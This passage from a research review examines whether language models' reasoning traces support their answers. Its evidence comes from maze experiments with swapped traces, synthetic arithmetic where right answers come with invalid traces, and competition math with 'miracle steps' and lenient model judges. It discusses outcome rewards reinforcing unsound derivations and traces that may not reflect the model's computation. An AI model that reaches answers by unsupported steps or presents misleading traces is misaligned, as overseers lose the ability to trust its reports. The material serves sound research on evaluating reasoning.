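| Three quarters | 60.0% | 18.2 | 41.8 | 91.2% | 12.0 | 79.2 |

The whole gain was supported when a quarter of the traces were swapped and entirely unsupported when three quarters were. GRPO reinforces any trace that precedes a correct plan, so it seems to strengthen whichever pattern already produces correct plans. The Wilson model almost never produced a correct plan after an invalid trace, so GRPO had few invalid traces to reinforce. The Searchformer-style model did so more often, and an outcome reward would not stop this from becoming more common. However, the paper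 gives GRPO results for only one training run of each model, so some of the contrast could be due to chance.

### A model that already knew language

The results look different for Qwen3-8B, a larger model with ordinary language training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with traces written in structured English.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
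|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The team considers these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But fine-tuning on plans alone also greatly improved on it, and adding swapped traces lowered accuracy on four of the five sets. The content of the traces apparently did matter for this model, since correct traces beat swapped ones on all five sets. On DFS mazes, correct traces added 21 points over plans alone, and every correct plan had a valid trace.

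### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), from the same research group, tried a similar experiment with factual questions in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They fine-tuned models on questions with supporting text, always with the correct answer. The traces named the type of question and the relevant facts, and both were wrong in the "incorrect" version.

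| Model and question set | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

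Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, so the results don't show the clear pattern found in the maze results. Traces of either kind helped greatly only for Qwen on MARCO, a set of real search queries.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are only weakly correlated. But they ran their statistical test only on models trained with incorrect traces, where one would expect a weak link. On CoTemp, a set of questions about overlapping events, those models picked the right fact surprisingly often (57% of the time for Qwen and 74% for the smaller Llama), even though their training traces cited wrong facts. The scoring may have been lenient, or the models may not have fully learned the false pattern.

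Some failed steps were also unnecessary for the answer. One question was where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. After training on correct traces, Qwen picked the right fact, that Hasratyan worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, but labeled the relation between the two periods "equal" instead of "during". This step is false, but a reader could find the employer without naming the relation.

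### When steps and answers improve together

Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?*, found a closer connection between steps and answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on five graph algorithms, using either only the final result or the correct state after every step. Training on the steps improved the final results on most of the algorithms. Both the steps and the final results improved on Dijkstra's algorithm, a close relative of A*, and on Prim's algorithm, which finds the network with the smallest total edge weight that connects every node. For many of the models trained on steps, step accuracy and final accuracy were related to a statistically significant degree.

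The models trained on steps also hallucinated fewer nodes and edges than those trained on final results alone. Simpler algorithms benefited less. Step training didn't improve the final results of breadth-first search, and it lowered final accuracy on depth-first search.

This counter-evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the test supplied the correct earlier steps before asking for the next one. The models never had to build on their own mistakes, as a maze model does over hundreds of lines. The benchmark shows that correct steps help a model that has them, but it can't show how often a model would write correct steps by itself, or whether it would reach the right answer without them.

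### Should people read traces as thinking?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2026), the maze team and several colleagues argue more broadly that people shouldn't treat a trace as a record of how a model reached its answer. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that some make sense to readers. But training text contains a lot of human reasoning, so a model could imitate its style without doing the corresponding computation. They recommend judging an answer by checking it directly.

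Their alternative is to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some extra text A may make a correct solution more likely:

P(correct answer given T and A) > P(correct answer given T alone).

Training would then teach the model to write a useful A for each task, whether or not a person could make sense of it. They call this idea speculative. It fits the swapped traces well but doesn't specify what the extra text does inside the network.

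*Performative Thinking?* (2025) also found only a loose connection between trace length and problem difficulty in the same kind of maze experiment. On familiar Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's trace lengths ranked almost exactly as A*'s did (a correlation of 0.98), but on Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with no maze between start and goal, the model solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space. A long trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a problem is hard, though these tests show this mainly for mazes unlike the training set.

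The maze results support the claim that a trace's meaning isn't necessary for a gain in accuracy, but not the stronger claim that models never use it. Training on swapped traces rewards a model for ignoring the trace's information about the maze, so its success reveals little about models trained on correct traces. The Wilson model's plans nearly always failed when its traces did, and correct traces gave Qwen3-8B its best results on DFS mazes. The validator also checks only the written search, so it can't identify the computation that produced the plan. A later section covers tests that address this more directly by changing a trace and measuring the effect on the answer.

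Replies to the position paper mostly disagree about how far to take its argument. *State over Tokens* (2025) accepts that traces don't faithfully explain a model's computation, but adds that they are an important part of the process and that people can sometimes read them as logical steps towards the answer. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a largely sympathetic blog post, goes further than the paper and doubts that anyone can look inside a language model's cognitive processes. That seems too pessimistic, at least for simple facts, since Yao and colleagues predictably changed models' answers by replacing the bridge entity inside the models.

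*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations that are often conflated. Traces may help because they contain useful facts and intermediate values, or because the extra tokens allow more computation. The paper reports evidence favoring content over length on problems like those in training, and states that an experiment on length must keep the same facts, operations and dependencies. The maze study does roughly the reverse by swapping traces, which keeps the format and overall range of lengths but removes the connection to the problem.

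## School arithmetic with a known dependency graph

A solution to a school word problem derives each new quantity from earlier ones, which is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning than the search recorded in a maze trace. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on synthetic word problems, called iGSM, and concluded that the models learn to reason and plan. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the training and scored answers and traces separately. The two scores nearly always agreed on familiar problems, but on the hardest ones 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid trace, though few of those traces clearly contain anything made up.

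### Counting the organs in a salt marsh

One iGSM problem gives four facts, reworded here:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter:

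| Letter | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The last two quantities don't appear in the problem but follow from the hierarchy of habitats, animals and organs. The walruses are irrelevant. The program that generates the problem also records its dependency graph, which has an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. This problem takes five operations, and problems with more operations are harder.

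With the graph, a second program can apply four checks to a trace:

1. Every letter must have a definition earlier in the trace.
2. Each step must use exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes. Writing m = A + w would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.
3. The arithmetic must be right modulo 23, so 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
4. The trace must end with the quantity in the question.

The checks don't cover which operation combines the inputs. In one problem, an enclosure has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none, and 1 lizard with 8, for a total of 20. The model assigned the lizard's bone count to the crocodiles and got 22, but the trace passed because it used the right six numbers and multiplied them correctly. At 20 operations, 4% of the valid traces led to a wrong answer, nearly all because of mix-ups like this. The checks would also accept a mix-up that happened to give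 the right answer.

### The case for reasoning and planning

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on only iGSM problems with up to 15 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps were also correct, so their scores measure S (right answers with valid traces) and exclude U (right answers with invalid traces). The model scored 99.1% on problems with 15 operations and 76.8% on problems with 23, which were longer than any it had trained on. It can't have memorized solution patterns, because there are at least 7 billion patterns for problems with 15 operations, and the team kept the training and test patterns separate.

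A more ordinary model also solved some iGSM problems longer than those in its training, though the effect was small. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model on text in which iGSM problems made up 0.09%.

Ye and colleagues' model also wrote minimal solutions, almost never computing a quantity that the question didn't need. The researchers took this as a sign of planning, since leaving out unneeded quantities requires working out which ones matter before writing the solution.

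The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to look for the plan itself. On one set of problems, the classifiers predicted whether the answer needed a given quantity with about 95% to 99.8% accuracy before the model wrote anything. When the model wrote an unneeded quantity, the classifiers had usually classified it as needed, so the mistake seems to have begun before the model started writing. A classifier can pick up information that a model never uses, but the match between the classifiers' errors and the model's suggests that the model was using this information. This match is better evidence of planning than the short traces are.

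### More broken traces on harder problems

Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe and tested their model on 4,096 problems at each level.

| Operations | Accuracy | S | U | Unsupported share of correct answers | Right answers among invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 41% (20 of 49) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0 | 6.3 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1 | 9.7 | 12.5% | 33% |
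| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2 | 14.5 | 21.4% | 34% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7 | 18.3 | 31.6% | 32% |

The model made more mistakes on longer problems, and the last column suggests that a steady fraction of them didn't affect the answer. The share of problems with an invalid trace rose from 1% at 15 operations to 58% at 23, but at every level beyond the training range, about a third of the invalid traces came with a right answer. The model doesn't seem to have found another route to the answer. Traces and answers also remained closely linked, since the model was still right 94% of the time at 23 operations when its trace was valid.

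The 31.6% figure depends on how well the training went. At 23 operations, Ye and colleagues' model had an S of 76.8%, nearly twice that of the reproduction, so at most 23% of its correct answers can have been unsupported. If a third of its invalid traces also came with right answers, that share would be about 9%. Puduppully and colleagues report the shortfall but don't explain it. Two of their own runs differed by about ten points in accuracy at 23 operations, and doubling the training hardly helped.

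On problems written by people, too, solutions with right answers contain errors more often when the problems are harder. *ProcessBench*, a 2024 benchmark, consists of solutions that people checked step by step. Among the solutions with right answers, 32.2% of those to OlympiadBench problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems had a faulty step. The shares were smaller on easier sets.

### How the answer survives

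Puduppully and colleagues also recorded why each of the 750 invalid traces with a right answer failed at 23 operations.

| Fault | Traces |
|---|---|
| The program could not parse the trace | 352 |
| Wrong reference, wrong order or repeated definition | 14 |
| Wrong input, but with the same value or result | 234 |
| Wrong input, but a multiplication by zero removed the error | 119 |
| Wrong input, and the wrong value reached the answer without changing it | 20 |
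| Wrong input, but no later step used the value | 4 |
| Defined a quantity that is not in the problem | 6 |
| Other mismatch with the graph | 1 |

None of the traces failed on arithmetic. Just over half, the 384 in the last six rows, passed every check a reader could do without looking back at the problem. The other failures can be very small. For example, one trace could not be parsed because it used a capital U where it had defined only a lowercase u.

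The six traces with an invented quantity are the clearest hallucinations. In a problem about grocery deliveries, the model defined "Historic Downtown's Deliveroo", which the problem doesn't mention, and then never used it. When the model uses a wrong input, it also misstates the problem, but the resulting number is often still correct. In one problem, a stork's thalamus count is 7 more than an owl's organ count. The model added 7 to the owl's cell count instead, but got the right number because the owl's organ and cell counts were both zero.

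Zeros make such luck common. Multiplying by zero gives zero whatever the other number is, so it can erase an earlier mistake, and about 15% of the problems have zero as their answer. Other errors are harmless for a better reason, which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on the wrong number. In a problem about zoos, the model computed one park's animal total as 15 instead of 6. A later quantity was 5 more than that total, and the answer depended only on the difference between the two, which is 5 whatever the total is.

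Puduppully and colleagues could separate the two kinds by keeping each trace's formulas and changing the numbers in the problem. The zoo trace would still give the right answer, while the stork trace would usually give a wrong one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted errors in a similar way by hand. Of 24 traces with a right answer and a reasoning error, only two had a substantive failure in the argument for that answer. Most of the others had errors in side remarks, abandoned or repaired attempts, or numbers that the conclusion didn't depend on.

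Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid trace doesn't prove that no useful reasoning happened inside the model, and that they didn't measure whether traces record the model's computation faithfully. Ye and colleagues' classifiers could help check this. If the classifiers found the right value inside the model where the trace used a wrong one, the mistake would have happened when the model wrote the trace.

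Training can also reward valid steps directly. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used related problems and a stricter check that also compares each quantity's value with the correct one. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps and answer were both right. By this measure, adding a reward for correct steps to the usual outcome reward improved results by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training.

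### Is a minimal trace a sign of planning?

The model's training traces were minimal, so it may just have copied their style. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, in a random valid order. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the original model, and 38% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out. Whether a model's traces are minimal therefore depends heavily on its training examples.

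When 10% of the training traces were minimal, the model wrote minimal traces for about 58% of the problems that had something to leave out, so it didn't just reproduce the mix it had seen. Training on traces that computed everything seemed to help on the longest problems. At 23 operations, two models trained this way scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while the three trained on minimal traces scored between 47.3% and 58.5%. The fuller traces may have helped by giving the models practice at writing longer solutions.

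There is another difficulty with reading minimal traces as plans. Every training question asked for the quantity at the end of the chain, on which nothing else depends. A model that always works towards the end of the chain will look as if it is choosing what the question needs. Puduppully and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They added more irrelevant sentences but kept the original question. At most 1.3% of the correctly answered problems had an unneeded quantity in the trace.
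- They kept the text but asked about a different quantity. In problems generated with 20 operations, the share with an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in the version with extra sentences.

Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities were steps toward answering the original question. In the manatee problem, the equivalent would be a model that is asked only for the salivary glands but also computes the organ totals. Ye and colleagues had already seen extra steps on such questions and attributed them to errors in the model's planning.

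Puduppully and colleagues conclude too strongly that minimality "fails" when the question changes. More than 90% of the correct solutions still contained no unnecessary steps, whereas a model that always ran to the end of the old chain would have added them to nearly every solution. The model may have avoided some unnecessary steps simply by stopping as soon as the requested quantity appeared. They are right that the standard test can't distinguish planning from following the chain, but their own test suggests that the model mostly responded to the question.

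### Scrambled and swapped traces

The team also trained models on damaged traces. In one version, they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace into an unreadable block. In another, they swapped in traces from unrelated problems, as in the maze study. The table shows answer accuracy, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
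|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm, since the 2-point lead at 23 operations is well within the variation between runs. The team shuffled whole sentences, so this scrambled about 21% of the tokens. None of these models' traces were valid, because each began with a block that the checker couldn't read, so "invalid" here mostly means unreadable rather than false. The sentences after the block were well formed. In one example with 30% shuffled, the model needed two values that belonged in the scrambled part, and it used the correct ones, 13 and 22.

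Swapped traces had helped greatly on Wilson mazes, but here they gave the model no visible help and did worse than no traces at every level in the table. The 81.7% is less impressive than it looks because nearly half of those problems take four operations or fewer, and the model trained without traces solved all of these too.

The failure begins well inside the training range, so unfamiliar problems aren't the main reason for it. The swapped model solved every four-operation problem, 57% of those with nine operations, and 30% of those with eleven. By 15 operations its accuracy was already close to the 15% baseline, so it could not fall much further on longer problems.

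The likely cause is the number of calculations that must happen in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a model can do without the content of its trace. In a single pass, information can move through only as many steps as the model has layers. To go further, the model has to write a token and read it back. In tests on algebra problems with known limits, small models with written steps were always right, whatever the problem's length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps.

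The text of a swapped trace has nothing to do with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues give two examples, one about sharks and one about newts. In both, the model wrote almost the same lines about canned peas and canned broth before giving the correct answer. Those lines can't have passed an intermediate result from one step to the next.

The limit isn't a fixed number of operations. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained to do multi-step arithmetic without written steps scored 100% on problems as long as those in its training data. It scored 99% on problems one step longer and nearly 90% on problems two steps longer.

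Explanations for the different maze results are still conjecture. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the arrangement of walls within a grid of the same size, whereas harder iGSM problems need longer chains of calculation. The form of the answer could also matter. A maze plan is a series of moves, and the model can use each move to choose the next even if the trace before the plan is useless, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number.

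Researchers could test the first explanation by evaluating models trained on swapped traces on larger mazes with longer routes and on short iGSM problems of an unfamiliar kind. If the length of the calculation is what matters, the models should fail on the mazes and do well on the iGSM problems.

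## Competition mathematics: right answers with broken derivations

A program could check the iGSM traces against the dependency graph behind each problem. Competition problems come without such a graph, so a program can compare the final answer with the official one, but people or other models have to judge the derivation. Two groups had derivations judged this way for models trained with RLVR. One found that many right answers still come with broken derivations, and the other found that the training makes derivations sounder. These findings can both be true because the groups made different comparisons.

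### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a right answer with an unsound derivation a "false positive" in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, rewarding only the final answer, then had it solve 170 problems four times each. These problems came from two American school competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) and two benchmarks (MATH-500 and OlympiadBench). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions had reached right answers. Four doctoral students then used the list to classify the solutions, adding to it where needed.

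| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
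| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that gives the right number | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct expression after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |

Overgeneralizations, neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases. In those 73, the model skips the proof of something true or fails to rule out a difficulty that never arises. A strict marker would deduct points for these omissions, but they aren't fabricated steps.

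The 43 miracle steps and numerical coincidences are more serious, because the derivation doesn't support the answer. In one coincidence, a solution gives a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22, but the problem asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way.

The annotators checked 859 right answers from this model and a second one trained with a different reward. They found flawed derivations behind 14% of the right answers on MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench.

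### An answer from nowhere

One problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that obey a certain rule. Take any n. Apply f to it g(n) + 1 times and call the result A. Then start again from n, apply g to it f(n) times and call the result B. The rule is that

A + B = f(n+1) − g(n+1) + 1,

whatever n is. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model proceeded as follows:

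1. It tried f(n) = n and g(n) = n. At n = 1 the equation became 2 = 1, so it rejected the pair.
2. It tried f(n) = n + 1 and g(n) = n, got 4 = 2, and rejected that pair too.
3. It announced a different approach and wrote f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no explanation. At n = 1 the equation became 2 = 2.
4. It declared this pair a solution without checking any other n.
5. To rule out other solutions, it considered only g(n) = 1. It also computed f applied twice to n as n², when the result is n.

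The last mistake would rule out the model's own answer, since n² + 1 = n + 1 fails for most n, but the model still gave its pair as the only solution.

Mang and colleagues classify the third step as a miracle step. It could also be ordinary trial and error, because this pair is one of the simplest left to try and checking it for every n takes one line. The solution does not prove that no other pair works. The instructions for their model judge describe a clearer case, in which a solution derives x = −827 from a wrong equation and then gives the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

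### Answering without any steps

Mang and colleagues suspect the model remembers some answers from its original training and jumps to them when a derivation fails. To test this, they had the model give only a final answer and listed its top 64 candidates, using a search method that tracks the most probable outputs. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

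This fits their suspicion, but the evidence is thin. If the 83% refers to the 21 cases in the table, the difference is about four cases. Finding the correct answer among 64 candidates is also weak evidence that the model memorized it. In one AIME problem, two players take turns removing tokens from a stack, and the task is to count the stack sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The model's other candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, which are close to a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. The model seems to have worked out that the winning sizes form a regular fraction of the total, but not which fraction.

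Mang and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the results, since AIME answers range from 0 to 999 and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. They acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation. Repeating the test on problems published after the model's training would help, because the model could still estimate those answers but couldn't recall them.

### Larger models from 2025

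The same team tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions, with one attempt each, and had people check the derivations. The checkers found flawed derivations behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

These error rates aren't general, because the team chose questions that its own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, always with a flawed derivation. The o4-mini solutions were also so brief that the annotators sometimes struggled to assess them. Most of the flaws the paper describes are skipped checks. In a geometry problem, for example, every model overlooked that four points on a line could come in different orders.

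### One good attempt in K

Both groups also measure how often a model succeeds when it can try a problem many times. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right,

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced CoT-Pass@K, which replaces c with the number of attempts that have both a right answer and a correct derivation. Mang and colleagues use much the same measure under the name Verified Pass@N.

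Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at a problem give the right answer and 1 of those 3 has a correct derivation. Pass@1, which is the accuracy for that problem, is 30%, and CoT-Pass@1, which is S, is 10%. With five attempts, Pass@5 is 92% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

At large K, a high Pass@K on AIME means little. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. The model that Mang and colleagues trained with an outcome reward had a Pass@1024 of about 58% on AIME 2024.

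CoT-Pass@K removes most of the credit for lucky answers, but it depends on the judge. At large K, a single wrongly accepted derivation is enough to count a problem as solved. If a judge accepts 3% of flawed derivations and a model produces 20 of them with the right answer, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is about 46%.

### Rewarding the derivation

To discourage false positives, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria include checking the conditions of an operation and linking each step to the next. A second small model learned to score solutions against the rubric, and its score replaced the reward for a right answer.

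On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher with the rubric reward, at about 84%. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model and judged these results, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to Gemini's scoring.

The human labels provide a more independent comparison.

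| Training | Right answers | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric reward | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

If both models attempted the same problems equally often, as the design suggests, the rubric reward produced 54 more right answers, and sound ones (S) account for 53 of the increase. But the number of flawed right answers didn't fall, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop in miracle steps.

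One likely reason is that the count of miracle steps leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric, so it excludes flaws that the rubric missed. Another is that some milder flaws became more common, with cases of outcome irrelevance rising from 67 to 118.

A printed example shows how different these flaws can be. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model treated each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because the point returns to its starting place every two rounds. The rubric-trained model used this pattern correctly, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end. Both solutions count as false positives,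 although the second contains a complete and correct argument.

### Why an outcome reward might favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that sound reasoning can improve even when the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of attempts with a correct derivation. A correct derivation leads to the right answer with probability α, and an incorrect one with probability β. The mean reward is then

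μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group of attempts are

correct derivation: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

incorrect derivation: −p(α − β) / σ.

As long as α is greater than β, correct derivations get a positive value on average and incorrect ones a negative value. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct derivations keeps rising during training.

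These averages don't show that a false positive, an incorrect derivation that reaches the right answer, gets +1.18, exactly as much as a correct derivation that does so. In this example, 57% of the right answers come from incorrect derivations. Training can therefore raise the reward either by making more derivations correct or by making the incorrect ones reach the right answer more often, which raises β. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as training proceeds, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

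The maze experiments are a counterexample. A valid trace guaranteed a correct plan, so α stayed above β throughout GRPO, yet the Searchformer-style model's share of valid traces fell and its β rose sharply. This may be because the theorem describes the average push on a single problem, while a real update changes parameters that all problems share. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when the model's existing biases happen to produce right answers.

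### What CoT-Pass@K found

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without RLVR training catch up with RLVR-trained ones on Pass@K when K is large. They took this as a sign that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each derivation several times.

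| Problems | Advantage of the trained model on CoT-Pass@K | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Persists at every K up to 1,024 | Training improved the derivations |
| AIME 2025 | Persists at every K, and especially large | The problems appeared after the base model's training |
| MATH-500 and AMC23 | Small | The base model already solves them in a few tries, through skill or recall |
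| Minerva | None | Many are physics problems with free-form answers, unlike the training problems |

Derivations were judged under three rules, which required one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. The trained model still scored highly on AIME under the strictest rule. Manual checks also found many cases in which the base model had reached a right answer through flawed reasoning.

The results of their own training run were more mixed. The share of right answers that had correct derivations began to rise almost immediately and kept rising. But even after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed derivations. On harder training questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers that had correct derivations.

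### Gains that reversed direction

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, followed the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B through 100 steps of GRPO. They picked 50 problems that the model had failed 64 times in a row before this training, and had another model judge the derivations in its further attempts.

| Stage | Accuracy | S | U | Valid among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 11.36% | 9.01 | 2.35 | 79.3% |
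| Step 100 | 13.79% | 9.57 | 4.22 | 69.4% |

Accuracy rose by 2.43 points between these stages, and about 77% of that gain was unsupported. But before training, only 41.6% of the right answers had a valid derivation. That share rose steeply at first and then fell part of the way back, so training appears to have made derivations sounder if the end is compared with the start, but less sound if step 100 is compared with step 40. These figures come from one training run on a very small model, and a change of half a point on 50 problems could easily be noise.

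The prompt also made a large difference. Lin and colleagues trained the model with a template that inserts an empty thinking section, so the untrained model tended to skip its usual long reasoning. With 192 attempts per problem, the untrained model found a valid derivation for 16% of the hard problems using this template and 50% using one that allowed it to think. The trained model reached 52%, so most of the apparent gain with many attempts came from restoring the long reasoning that the template had suppressed.

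This may reconcile the two sides in the debate over Pass@K, at least for this model. It doesn't directly explain the AIME results of Wen and colleagues, because Qwen2.5 has no thinking switch. They would need to try several prompts on the base model to find out how much of its poor results were due to the prompt.

### Can the judges tell?

CoT-Pass@K requires a judge to find flaws in solutions with right answers, the task at which model judges are weakest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight model judges on 237 solutions to hard physics questions. The solutions contained mistakes that three leading models made naturally. The labels combined marks from physicists, a debate between two models and a final decision by the lead author.

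When the researchers gave the judges the correct answer, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but no more of the flawed ones with right answers. On solutions with right answers, the judges' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of clean ones passed) was 0.59 without the correct answer and 0.60 with it. Guessing would score 0.50. Only 24 of these solutions were flawed, most in minor ways, so the estimate is imprecise.

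To isolate the effect of the answer, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave the judges solutions with wrong answers and said the answers were correct. The judges flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. They passed 55% of the solutions in which they had earlier located the first error exactly.

Sun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in mathematics. Judges often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked flaws in the derivation or invented justifications for them. Process reward models had similar trouble.

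Judges can also be too harsh. When human annotators checked Gemini's verdicts, they found that it had accepted only 9 of 304 flawed solutions but rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. By their standard, 24% of the solutions it rejected were sound, and on MATH-500 more than half were, although Mang and colleagues write that it makes "very few spurious accusations". Gemini's prompt described six kinds of flaw and asked it to look for imprecise points, which probably made it stricter than a judge with a general grading instruction.

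How a study defines an error matters just as much. The physics study didn't count a missing proof as an error, and 16% of right answers contained an error. Mang and colleagues did count missing proofs, and their annotators found errors in 35% of right answers. Even with an agreed definition, the physicists' verdict on whether a solution contained an error differed from the model debate's in about a fifth of cases.

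A judge used to compare two models must, above all, treat both alike. Gemini seems to have done so, rejecting 16% of the sound solutions from the outcome-trained model and 17% from the rubric-trained one. Wen and colleagues' comparison is more vulnerable to uneven judging, because a base model may write shorter or messier derivations that a judge rejects for their style.

### Why the findings differ

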